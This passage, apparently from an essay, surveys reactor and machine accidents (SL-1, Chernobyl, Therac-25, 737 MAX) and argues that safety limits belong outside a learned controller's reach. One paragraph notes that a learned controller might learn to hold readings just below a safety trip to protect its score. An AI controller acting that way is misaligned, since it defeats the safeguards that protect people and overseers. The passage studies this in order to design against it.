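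How large a push can the fuel withstand? Engineers estimate this with the Nordheim–Fuchs model, which treats the pulse as so quick that no heat leaves the fuel and the delayed neutrons don't matter. Let Δk be the part of the inserted reactivity above one dollar, T the average rise in fuel temperature since the pulse began, α the reactivity lost per degree, C the heat capacity of the fuel and P the power. Then

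dP/dt = (Δk − αT) P/Λ  and  C dT/dt = P

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dP/dT = (C/Λ)(Δk − αT). If the starting power is negligible, this leads to

P = (C/Λ)(Δk T − ½αT²)

Power peaks when the fuel has warmed by Δk/α, which is just enough to cancel the excess reactivity. But a reactor at peak power is still heating its fuel as fast as it ever will, so the temperature keeps climbing while the power comes down. Power returns to zero only when the average rise reaches

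T = 2Δk/α

Neither C nor Λ appears in this result. They affect the pulse's height and duration, but not how hot the fuel gets.

For one American TRIGA, α is 5.30 × 10⁻⁵ per degree when the fuel is cold, and the hottest spot in the core warms 3.69 times as much as the average. The fuel starts at 20 °C and must stay below 1,100 °C, so the hottest spot can rise by 1,080 degrees and the average by 1,080/3.69 = 293 degrees. Solving for Δk gives 5.30 × 10⁻⁵ × 293/2 = 0.00776, or $1.03 after dividing by β. Adding back the first dollar gives a largest safe insertion of about $2.03. With a generation time of 40 microseconds, the power in such a pulse would reach about 1,000 megawatts, comparable to the electrical output of a large power station, for about a fiftieth of a second.

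Larger insertions soon exceed the limit, as the same formula shows:

| Sudden insertion | Average temperature rise | Hottest fuel |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 142 °C | 540 °C |
| $2.00 | 283 °C | 1,060 °C |
| $2.50 | 425 °C | 1,590 °C |
| $3.00 | 566 °C | 2,110 °C |

Every additional 10 cents of reactivity makes the hottest spot about 100 degrees hotter. The formula overstates the higher temperatures because it holds α at its cold value, although the feedback strengthens as the fuel warms. Even so, the feedback clearly prevents damage to the fuel only up to a certain size of reactivity increase, though it opposes any increase.

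The largest safe insertion also depends on the state of the core. If the reactor is running at about 1 megawatt, its fuel averages 200 °C before the pulse, which leaves less room for heating. With fresh fuel, stronger feedback at that temperature more than makes up for the difference, and the largest safe insertion is between $2.25 and $2.36, depending on the type of fuel. Heavily used fuel has weaker feedback, and the worst case among the fuels considered, with 39% of the uranium-235 burned up, allows only $1.90. A designer who wants a limit that holds for every controller has to use $1.90, since a controller may act at the worst moment.

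Simnad and colleagues report tens of thousands of such pulses in routine operation, with peak fuel temperatures between 500 and 800 °C. Experimenters also pulsed one core to more than 1,100 °C hundreds of times before a few fuel elements deformed beyond the cautious tolerance, which suggests that the 1,100 °C limit has some margin. The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia also pulses its TRIGA.

The feedback ends the surge but does not shut the reactor down. As the fuel cools after a pulse, the core regains the lost reactivity. If the rod stays out, the power settles at the level that keeps the average fuel temperature ρ/α above its starting point. For a $1.50 insertion, that is a rise of 212 degrees, compared with 142 degrees during the pulse. A controller that withdraws the rod slowly reaches the same power level without a pulse. In both cases the core keeps producing heat, which the surrounding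 water must carry away. For this reason, the pulsing rod on a TRIGA normally drops back in shortly after each pulse.

The fuel limits the temperature that a sudden insertion of reactivity can cause, but the size of the insertion depends on the rods. If the whole core holds less than $1.90 of excess reactivity, no rod movement can insert more than that. A core with a larger reserve needs another way to keep a controller from inserting it all at once, such as slow rod motors or a mechanical stop on the pulsing rod. Reactivity can also come from outside the control system. Researchers place experiments in the core, and if one that absorbs many neutrons is suddenly ejected, the effect is the same as pulling out a rod.

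### A power reactor with its pumps switched off

TRIGA pulses test how a reactor responds to too much control, while two tests in Idaho on 3 April 1986 examined how one responds to too little. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small power plant that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core and main pumps sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, which was its coolant. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how engineers at Argonne National Laboratory twice removed the cooling at full power without scramming the reactor, that is, without dropping in the control rods to shut it down.

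In the first test they cut the power to the coolant pumps, as a blackout would. They had bypassed the scrams that would normally respond to a loss of flow. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds, after which natural convection moved the sodium, with some help from a small battery-powered pump. As the flow slowed, the sodium passing through the core became hotter and the core's metal parts expanded. The expanded core let more neutrons escape, which reduced its reactivity and therefore its power.

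How hot the fuel gets depends largely on how quickly the pumps stop, because the power takes time to fall. Before the tests, Planchon and colleagues calculated the highest temperature the fuel's metal cladding might reach, with uncertainties included. For full-power tests, it was 604 °C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, 672 °C if they took 300, and 802 °C if they took 95. The normal limit for upsets of this kind was 715 °C, so the blackout test needed a special allowance. To justify it, the team heated fuel samples in furnaces and then ran one fuel assembly at high temperature in the reactor until its cladding leaked. The leak released some gas but did no other harm, which showed that the new limit was conservative.

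Sodium temperatures measured near the top of an instrumented assembly agreed well with the calculations. Peak temperatures stayed well below any safety limit set by the fuel or by sodium boiling, and the sodium leaving the core then tended to return to about its original temperature. The test damaged neither the core nor the plant. The team had worked up to it over almost a year with 18 milder tests, starting at a sixth of full power.

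For the second test, the engineers restored normal conditions and then stopped the flow in the secondary loop, which carries heat from the sodium pool to the steam generator. The pool warmed, and by the time the sodium entering the core was about 42 °C hotter, the reactor had shut itself down. The top of the core became cooler than it had been at full power, so this test was gentler than the first and the normal scrams could stay connected.

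The reactor could limit its own power largely because its fuel was metal. When a reactor's power drops, its fuel cools, which adds back some of the reactivity that the expanding core has removed. Metal conducts heat so well that the fuel was never much hotter than the sodium around it, and its cooling therefore added back little reactivity. Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside, so Planchon and colleagues expected a sodium-cooled reactor with oxide fuel to respond much less favourably to the same loss of cooling.

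Before the loss-of-flow tests, the engineers cut the power to the motors that drive the control rods. Their analysis had shown that a motor running a rod out of the core during a test "could easily overpower the reactivity feedbacks" and cause unacceptable temperatures. If the run-out began at low power and low flow, two of the normal protections, the scrams for excess power and for high temperature at the core outlet, would not have worked in time. A special temperature scram fitted for the tests might have worked in time, but the team preferred to make the run-out impossible. The rods could still drop into the core quickly if something went wrong.

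EBR-II was therefore safe when its control system did nothing, but not necessarily whatever its control system did. Going from zero to full power changed its reactivity by only about 30 cents, so a little warming was enough to shut the reactor down when cooling was lost. But a control rod able to add more than 30 cents could cancel the whole effect. However, a reactor that needs so little reactivity to reach full power can manage with weaker rods, which would reduce the harm a controller could do.

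The pumps were another vulnerability. According to the analysis for the high-power tests, a rapid stop of both pumps would require a scram to keep temperatures within limits. To make the pumps slow down gradually, the team had upgraded their electronic drives so that each motor stayed connected to a spinning generator set and used up the set's stored energy. This protection relied on inertia, but also on a drive controller to maintain the connection. A learned controller with command of the drives might be able to break that connection.

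Planchon and colleagues presented the results as a basis for future tests of overpower accidents, in which something adds reactivity. They also suggested relying on natural feedback to handle expected equipment failures, with a much simplified scram system as the backup.

### One rod too far

An accident at another Idaho reactor shows the danger of lifting a single control rod too far. SL-1 was a small prototype power plant that the US Army built for remote bases. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three men were working on top of the reactor, which was shut down. Their job included lifting the central control rod a short way by hand to reconnect it to its drive. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, moving the rods about 8 centimetres was safe. Investigators later concluded that one of the men had lifted the central rod much further.

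The reactor went prompt critical and released so much heat in four milliseconds that the water around the fuel flashed to steam. Steam is much less dense than water and slows neutrons poorly, so it stopped the chain reaction. SL-1 therefore also had a feedback that ended its own power surge, but it acted too late to prevent the damage. A fifth of the fuel melted, and the steam drove the water above it upwards at about 49 metres per second. The water hit the lid hard enough to throw the entire vessel 2.7 metres into the air, and all three men died.

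The rod was light enough for the men to lift by hand, without a motor or computer, and they pulled it out faster than its normal drive could have. That one rod held enough reactivity to take the reactor from shut down to well past prompt critical. The first remedy is to spread the reactivity over more rods, so that the reactor stays shut down even with any one of them fully withdrawn. Regulators now generally require this condition, often called the stuck-rod criterion. It protects against one bad rod movement, but not against the many that a controller could make if it can move all the rods.

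### Feedback of the wrong sign

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, 23 days after the EBR-II tests. It was a Soviet RBMK, which uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Because the graphite does most of the slowing, the water's main nuclear effect is to absorb neutrons. When the water boils, less of it remains to absorb neutrons, so reactivity rises and the reactor's power increases, which boils more water.

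The RBMK's fuel lost reactivity as it heated. At normal power this offset the reactivity added by steam, but at low power it did not. On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the operators were running the reactor at low power with most of the control rods withdrawn, to test whether a turbine spinning down could power the pumps for a short time.

The design's second flaw was in the control rods. Sections of graphite attached below them displaced water from the core while the rods were out. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods started to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and at first added reactivity there. Power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor.

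This kind of plant is awkward for a learned controller. Where feedback is negative, a controller that does nothing usually leaves the reactor no worse off. The Chernobyl reactor had states in which it was dangerous to do nothing and also dangerous to give the standard safe command, which was to insert all the rods. A safety filter that gave that command would have repeated the operators' mistake. After the accident, engineers gave the remaining RBMK reactors more highly enriched fuel, fixed absorbers and redesigned rods. These changes reduced the steam effect and removed the initial rise in reactivity.

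### Heat that continues after the chain reaction stops

A reactor keeps producing heat even after a complete shutdown, because the fragments left by fission continue to decay. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is about 6% of the power the reactor was running at, and after a day it is about half a percent. Reactivity feedback does not affect this heat, so the plant must have some way to lose it.

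China tested a reactor that limits its own power on a commercial scale in 2023. The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, has two helium-cooled reactor modules that together drive a 210-megawatt turbine. The fuel consists of thousands of graphite balls containing tiny uranium particles. Each particle has a ceramic coating that holds in radioactive material at temperatures up to about 1,600 °C. In August and September 2023, engineers cut off the cooling to each module in turn while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Both modules cooled down without emergency or powered cooling, as heat moved through the graphite to the vessel wall and then to the surroundings.

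As in the heated room, the highest temperature depends on how fast heat can escape. Here the heat source weakens by itself, and the designers kept each module small and its core narrow so that heat could reach the wall quickly enough. A core ten times as powerful with the same surface would fail this test. The guarantee depends on the module's size and shape, which no controller can change, and on an intact path for the heat. It covers a plant that has lost its cooling, but not one where a controller pulls out control rods at the same time.

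### Learned controllers in simulated reactors

Researchers have proposed neural networks to control reactors since at least the 1990s, and interest has grown with plans for microreactors, which are small enough to run in remote places with few staff. Nearly all of this work is still simulated. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning*, Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2024) trained a network to set the 12 control drums of a simulated 4-megawatt reactor. The drums surround the core and have absorber on one side, so turning them changes the reactivity. The network kept the multiplication factor within 0.0001 of critical, which would be slightly more than one cent in the TRIGA above, and balanced the power across the core to within about 0.2%.

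The network's task left out most of what a safety limit depends on. The network chose drum angles between 0 and 180 degrees at three moments in the fuel's life: fresh, after two years and after four. The task did not model the time between those moments. The reward covered criticality and balance but not temperature or how fast the drums turned. In a real reactor, turning a drum from one good position to another in a tenth of a second might cause a dangerous power pulse on the way.

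Later work also covers changes over time. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) reports that a learned controller matched a simulated microreactor's output to demand better than the industry-standard method, especially in imperfect conditions. The University of New Mexico's Institute for Space and Nuclear Power Studies loaded trained networks onto an industrial controller, of the kind used in real plants, connected to a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor. The networks withdrew the control rods to start up the reactor and kept them within 0.7% of their target positions.

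*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such studies generally use simplified reactor models because detailed ones take too long to run. The most common, the point kinetics model, treats the neutron population as uniform throughout the core. This is good enough for tracking total power but cannot reveal hot spots. In the TRIGA calculation, the hottest spot warmed almost four times as much as the average. A controller trained on a point kinetics model could therefore find commands that look harmless in the simulation but overheat part of a real core.

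Language models have also moved reactor control rods in simulation. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to write rod movements as text. A physics simulator then carried out each movement and calculated the resulting power. The model brought the reactor to within 1% of the requested power in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, errors of more than 10% no longer occurred in the sampled scenarios.

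That is a large improvement, but about one run in 12 still missed the 1% target. Each run was also a single manoeuvre under normal conditions, with no faulty sensors. Lee and colleagues say that their system is not a safety solution by itself and place it inside a larger architecture that checks and monitors it. A success rate measures how often a controller gives good commands. The worst that a bad command could do depends on the reactivity in the rods, how fast they move and how strongly the fuel responds, none of which a better language model would change.

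### A learned controller on a real reactor

In July 2026 a learned controller adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes. The team first controlled the power from Idaho with a conventional digital loop. It then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia exchanged data with the reactor in real time, and nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand. The adjustments were small and evened out fluctuations in power.

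PUR-1 is a low-risk place to try this. It produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It is also the only US reactor licensed to run on an all-digital control system, but the remote commands did not go to that system.

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reactor's control system sends measurements through a one-way link to a computer model of the reactor. Commands from the model go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, where a motor moves an auxiliary rod. The rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and moving it changes the reactivity slightly. The reactor's three control rods and its safety system work independently of the rig. The rig accepts conventional,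 predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers, all of which can move only the auxiliary rod.

Limiting the controller to one weak rod comes closer to a controller-independent limit than anything in the simulations. The controller can only move the rod back and forth as fast as its motor allows. If the rod's full travel is worth less than a dollar of reactivity, no sequence of commands to it can make a critical reactor prompt critical, whether the commands come from a well-trained network or an attacker. Adding even a few cents would slowly raise the power, and if nobody compensated, the rise would have to be stopped by the fuel's feedback or by the reactor's own shutdown system, which the learned controller cannot command.

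Other protections in Purdue's work are in software and cover fewer controllers. The predictive controller plans its rod movements within limits on power, inserted reactivity and how fast the power may change, but a replacement controller would not have to respect them. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the work at Purdue, also outlines a semi-autonomous design in which fixed rules narrow the choice of actions, a neural network forecasts the effect of each one, and the software discards any action forecast to break a safety constraint. Unlike the protection from the auxiliary rod's limited strength, that last check depends on the forecast being right.

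Purdue's engineers see this as preparation for fleets of small reactors in remote places, with one control room supervising several from hundreds of miles away. A commercial operator would want the learned controller to follow demand over a wide range of power, not just smooth out fluctuations. That would require stronger control rods, which would leave a smaller safety margin than the one that protects PUR-1.

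### A reactor that needs a beam

Another way to limit a reactor is to build it so that it can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. China is building such a reactor, called CiADS, near Huizhou in Guangdong province. *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电* (叶 and 刁, 2026) describes how it will work. An accelerator will drive protons at about 80% of the speed of light into a metal target. The collisions will knock out many neutrons, which will cause fissions in a surrounding core cooled by molten lead and bismuth. The core is subcritical (k stays below 1), so the chain reaction dies out as soon as the beam stops. If the whole site loses power, passive air cooling is meant to carry away the decay heat.

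The limit is easy to calculate. Each neutron from the target starts a chain whose generations shrink by a factor of k, so the total number of neutrons is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.97 that is about 33 neutrons for each one from the target. The reactor's power is proportional to the strength of the beam, so a controller that commands only the accelerator cannot push the power above about 33 times what the strongest beam would produce without the chain reaction. This limit is much like the heater's maximum power, and it is sensitive to k as the heated room was to heat loss. At k = 0.985 the factor doubles to about 67, and as k approaches 1 it grows without limit. The guarantee therefore depends on everything that can change k, including the fuel loading, the core's temperature and any control rods.

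In July 2026 the Institute of Modern Physics, which is building CiADS, announced a plan to use AI in the design, commissioning, operation and maintenance of accelerator-driven reactors. *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (孙 and 郑, 2026) reports that the plan combines data, physical models and expert experience, and that the institute says this resolves the conflict between opaque AI and an industry that tolerates no safety failures. Running a reactor below criticality changes the safety problem, but it also couples the accelerator, the target and the core so tightly that keeping them stable for long periods is hard.

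The plan is still at an early stage, and CiADS is not due to reach full power until 2030. When it does, the subcritical core would prevent a runaway chain reaction whatever an AI system did with the beam, as long as nothing raised k to 1. The controller would still set the beam's strength, and it would also turn the beam off unless the designers give the off switch to a separate system. If the coolant were failing, a strong beam could still overheat the fuel while k stayed at 0.97.

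## Keeping the limit out of the controller's reach

Every limit so far depends on a few numbers, such as a heater's maximum power, the rate at which a room loses heat or the reactivity held in a control rod. A controller that can change one of those numbers can change the limit. The heated room was a mild example, where closing the motorised vent raised the limit from 50 to 80 °C.

Let p stand for everything the limit depends on. The plant moves from state x to F(x, p, u) under command u, and p itself may change to G(x, p, u). Let P be the set of values of p that the designer has allowed for. A limit is independent of the controller if

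for all x in S, all p in P and all u in U, F(x, p, u) is in S and G(x, p, u) is in P

This is the earlier condition for a controller-independent limit, with p counted as part of the state. Either no command can change p, or the designer has calculated the limit for the worst value that commands can produce.

In practice p has five main parts. An oven with a safety cut-out has all of them:

- The actuator's real range is what the hardware can do. If the software in the 550°F oven never asks for more than 68% power, the heater can still deliver 100%.
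- The plant's physical condition includes anything that wears, clogs or shifts. A relay might last 100,000 switchings, which a controller that switches the heater once a second would use up in about 28 hours. The contacts may then weld shut, although every single command was a normal one.
- The sensors must measure the plant whatever the controller does. If the controller also runs a fan, it might blow cool air over the thermometer.
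- The protective device must work without the controller's help. A cut-out that opens the same worn relay is useless once the contacts have welded.
- The device's settings matter as much as the device. If the cut-out's 390°F threshold sits in memory that the controller can write to, one command can make it 500°F.

### When the controls work against the feedback

EBR-II cooled itself down in 1986 with its rod drives switched off. Most safety analyses of such reactors similarly leave out the normal control system when calculating how the plant responds to an upset, according to Passerini, Ponciroli and Vilim's *Impact of Active Control on Passive Safety Response Characteristics* (2017). But that system commands pumps and rods, and it may move them in the wrong direction. Passerini and colleagues call this passive safety override and point out that ignoring it makes a reactor look safer than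 it may be.

A controller can override a safety limit without malfunctioning or being malicious. When EBR-II's pumps stopped, the core expanded, which lowered the power. A controller told to hold the power constant would respond by adding reactivity, cancelling the feedback that was protecting the fuel. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1989) report in *LMR Design to Facilitate Control* that they ran into this problem with EBR-II's automatic rod drive.

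A minor incident at the same reactor shows how much the choice of an ordinary controller can matter. In March 1987 something, probably sodium oxide, jammed one of the main pumps, and the falling flow triggered a shutdown. Planchon and colleagues then simulated the same fault in the same reactor without the shutdown, controlling the secondary loop in two different ways. When the secondary flow stayed constant, the sodium entering the core became cooler, which added reactivity. After about seven minutes the power began to rise, and the core's outlet temperature eventually passed the point that would have triggered another shutdown. When a controller instead adjusted the secondary flow to hold the inlet temperature constant, the power fell along with the flow through the core, and the core stayed well within its limits.

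The companion paper, *Impact of Active Control on Passive Safety Response Characteristics* (Ponciroli, Passerini and Vilim, 2017), simulated a sodium-cooled reactor in which one actuator at a time ran to its hard limit and the emergency shutdown failed. It found "very limited opportunity" for the control system to override the feedback, provided that the designers had accounted for the control system's effects from the start.

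That is encouraging for conventional plants, but it may not hold for a learned controller. Ponciroli and colleagues considered one failed controller at a time because each controller in their plant had one input and one output and shared no signals with the others. A neural network that reads every sensor and commands every actuator removes that separation. It could slow the pumps and add reactivity at the same time, and training might teach it to coordinate the two.

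### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a powerful electron beam at a target, and that beam was dangerous if it reached a patient directly. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

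An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electronic circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked unsafe settings. When the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25, it left out some of this hardware and relied more on software, so the program that set up the beam was also the main safeguard against an unsafe one.

Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator corrected the treatment mode within that time, one part of the program used the new mode while another kept the old one. Nothing in the software checked that the two agreed. The clinic's physicist had to practise typing quickly before he could reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist told him that the typing had to be fast.

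The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25, but the bug never injured anyone because the Therac-20's protective circuits were outside the controller. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, and then ran for months without trouble. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and when some of these triggered the bug, the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

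Such an intense beam also saturated the Therac-25's radiation detectors, called ion chambers, so they indicated a *low* dose. The Tyler physicist's first measurement of the fault had the same flaw, giving about 804 rads. After he adjusted his equipment, he put the dose at more than 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000. Although no command altered the detectors or their wiring, the controller could still make them give false readings by driving the machine outside the range they were built for.

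AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis excluded programming errors, so at best the figures described failures of the computer's hardware.

The company's first remedy after Tyler was to tell clinics to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. This removed a dangerous command, but it blocked only one known route to the fault and did not reduce the beam's power. The final repairs included a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Previously, the machine had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Leveson returned to the subject decades later in *The Therac-25*, warning that software often controls the hardware backups that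 remain.

### A limit on each command but not on the total

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the control column feel heavier when the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. It worked by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail. Pilots can counter the stabiliser with the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind it, but only to a limited extent.

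The first version of MCAS was limited to turning the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee found that Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots reported poor handling near a stall at low speed. Boeing did not update some of the certification documents to describe the wider role of MCAS.

The limit also applied to each activation separately. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that every command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. If a faulty sensor kept indicating a steep angle, MCAS waited until the pilot had used the electric trim switch to correct the stabiliser, and five seconds after the pilot released the switch it pushed the nose down again. Even a brief correction reset it. After n full activations the total is therefore

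2.5n degrees − whatever the pilots have corrected

up to the stabiliser's mechanical stop. Two uncorrected activations already come to 5 degrees, more than eight times the original limit. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, counts four on the second flight. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, includes findings that AirInsight reproduces. Boeing's simulator tests for its hazard assessment had never let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees, and the elevator alone could not counter the accumulated movement.

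People at Boeing had seen parts of the problem. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS, since it used only one of the aircraft's two at a time. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS undoing his corrections. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Those at a review meeting decided against a redesign. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

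The airliner had one protection that MCAS could not reach, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. On the flight before the first crash, the crew of the same aircraft faced the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. But the switches work only if someone uses them in time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to deal with a runaway stabiliser and called the result catastrophic.

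The FAA required changes to most of the parts that had failed. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator to control the aircraft, so the limit now applies to the stabiliser's position. Another monitor compares the two flight computers' commands and can shut down erroneous commands. These protections are themselves software, and they cover a bad sensor or one bad computer, but not every program that someone could load into both computers.

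### Attacks that use normal commands

Accidents like these happen without anyone intending harm. Three well-known cases from industry involve people who chose the commands deliberately.

In a 2007 test called Aurora, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending ordinary commands to its switching equipment at moments when the resulting mechanical shocks would damage it. The switching equipment had been capable of destroying the generator all along. As with the mass on a spring, the damage depended on the timing of the commands.

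Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing how fast they spun. Meanwhile, it fed the operators normal-looking readings, so neither they nor any software that relied on those readings had a reason to intervene.

In 2017, the attackers behind the Triton malware broke into the programmable safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ordinary control system and were meant to shut the plant down if it became dangerous. The intrusion was discovered because some of the controllers tripped and stopped the plant. A safety system is easier to maintain if engineers can reprogram it over a network, but anyone who gets onto that network can then reach its settings.

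### Designing for the worst command

Idaho National Laboratory developed much of the engineering response, known as cyber-informed engineering. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. Engineers who use it assume that an intruder may get past ordinary cybersecurity defenses, and they work out what the equipment could then do.

Chemical companies already keep tables for each vessel and pump that list what might go wrong, what could cause it, and which safeguards would stop it. Security reviewers use these tables to check whether someone could produce each cause with digital commands, and whether they could disable every safeguard the same way. If both are possible and the consequences are serious, the plant needs a safeguard that does not run on software.

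For example, a pump might be able to deliver 12 bar to a vessel built for 10. A pressure alarm and an automatic valve protect the vessel, but both are programmable. One remedy is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. Another is a pump that can deliver at most 9 bar. The equivalent for a turbine is a mechanical overspeed trip, in which a spinning weight moves outwards and releases a catch when the shaft turns too fast.

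Each of these measures has drawbacks. A relief valve needs regular testing and somewhere safe to discharge. A mechanical trip can stop a machine that is working properly, and a smaller pump leaves less capacity when the plant needs it. All of them cover only the hazards that someone thought to put in the table.

### A control rod worth four cents

The EBR-II reactor is one example, although its engineers were considering failures rather than intruders. From full power, the reactor could take about 14 cents of extra reactivity before its fuel exceeded the approved temperatures, and a single control rod held about five times that much.

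Planchon and colleagues proposed to limit the rod to about 4 cents above the full-power point. Going from zero to full power used up about 28 cents, so 4 cents should raise the power by 4/28, or 14%, before the feedback cancels it. Their analysis predicted about 15%. They also simulated the harder case, in which the pumps stop, the shutdown fails and the automatic drive adds the whole 4 cents to keep the power up. The sodium did not boil and the fuel's cladding did not fail.

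The reactor then needed another way to change its power. In 1987 tests, the team used the feedback. They raised the temperature of the sodium entering the core from 363 to 383 °C, and the power fell from 96% to about 50% without the control rods moving. In another test, they controlled the power by changing the speed of the main pumps.

This method is slow. The team raised the inlet temperature by about half a degree a minute, which changes the power by roughly 1.5% a minute. The fuel also loses reactivity as it burns. In one test of about ten hours, that loss alone lowered the power by 3%, equivalent to about 0.8 cents. At that rate it would use up the 4 cents in two days, and someone would have to reset the rod's range. If the learned controller could reset it, the limit would no longer be independent of the controller. A mechanical stop that a technician moves by hand would keep the setting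 out of the controller's reach, but the technician would have to move it regularly.

A more serious objection is that the pumps and valves can add reactivity too. Planchon and colleagues predicted that a turbine valve stuck wide open would raise the power by about 10%, and a secondary pump at full speed by about 25%. In each case the size of the equipment limits the increase. But they predicted the effect of each failure separately. Each degree of cooling in the incoming sodium adds about 0.7 cents of reactivity, so a drop of 6 °C is worth as much as the entire rod. A controller that commands the rod, the pumps and the valve could combine these effects, and an analysis of separate failures would not reveal the worst combination.

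Planchon and colleagues expected the restriction to be worthwhile because engineers would have more freedom to try advanced control methods within a physical outer bound. The same argument applies to a neural network, provided that the bound covers everything the network can command.

### Four ways to arrive at a bad command

Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often random failures occur, such as a relay welding shut or a sensor drifting. If two parts fail independently, each with probability one in a thousand, the probability that both fail is one in a million. AECL arrived at its tiny probabilities through this kind of reasoning. The calculation is invalid when a single controller can cause both failures, because they are no longer independent.

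Operators' mistakes stay close to their normal work, such as skipping a step or correcting an entry faster than the designer expected. The mistakes also depend on who the operators are, which is why the fuses in Chicago blew with new students and not with experienced staff. Any failure rate measured at that machine would have depended on its users as much as on its software.

An attacker can study the plant and pick the worst sequence, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. They can also wait until a safeguard is out for maintenance.

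A learned controller may find a dangerous sequence of actions without intending harm, because each step raises its score, as with the well-timed pushes on the spring. If a safety trip interrupts its work and lowers its score, it may learn to keep the readings just below the trip's threshold. Copies of the same network also share the same faults, so the controllers at twenty plants could make the same mistake in the same week.

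The time it takes to find a damaging sequence of commands depends heavily on how the commands are chosen. Suppose that a plant takes 20 on-or-off commands an hour and that only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences damages it. Random commands would take about 120 years on average to produce that sequence. An attacker with a good model of the plant could work it out in advance and carry it out in one hour. A controller that learns by trial and error could find it in about 21 hours if each command that matches the sequence raises its score a little, because it can change one command at a time and keep the changes that help. If the score rises only when all 20 commands match, the controller does no better than chance. The 120-year average is therefore not a reliable estimate for an attacker or a learning controller.

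Some probabilities still apply when a learned controller replaces random faults, but the risk also depends on how often the controller raises the pressure. Suppose a relief valve sticks one time in a hundred when the pressure should open it. If random faults raise the pressure that high once in ten years, the vessel bursts about once in a thousand years. A controller that raises it that high every day would burst the vessel in about a hundred days, even though the valve is just as reliable. With the smaller pump, the number of attempts makes no difference because the pressure never reaches 10 bar.

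## Passivity: stability from limits on energy

A smaller pump can protect a vessel because the designer knows what pressure the vessel withstands. Robot designers often lack that kind of knowledge. A robot that picks up tools, leans on tables and bumps into people keeps changing its own plant, since whatever it touches becomes part of what the controller is moving. Control theorists handle this by keeping track of energy, which they can do without knowing what the robot will touch. They call a system passive if it cannot give out more energy than it had stored and has since received. (The term has nothing to do with passive safety in reactors.)

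### Energy in a mass on a spring

The mass on a spring from earlier is passive. Its stored energy is

S = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is the velocity of the mass. Multiplying the equation of motion by v gives

dS/dt = Fv − cv² ≤ Fv

The controller supplies power Fv, the force times the velocity, and the damper turns cv² into heat, so the stored energy never rises faster than Fv.

The control theorist Jan Willems generalised this in 1972. As Willems (2006) restates the definition, a system with state x, input u and output y is dissipative if it has a storage function S(x), which is never negative, and a supply rate s(u, y), such that

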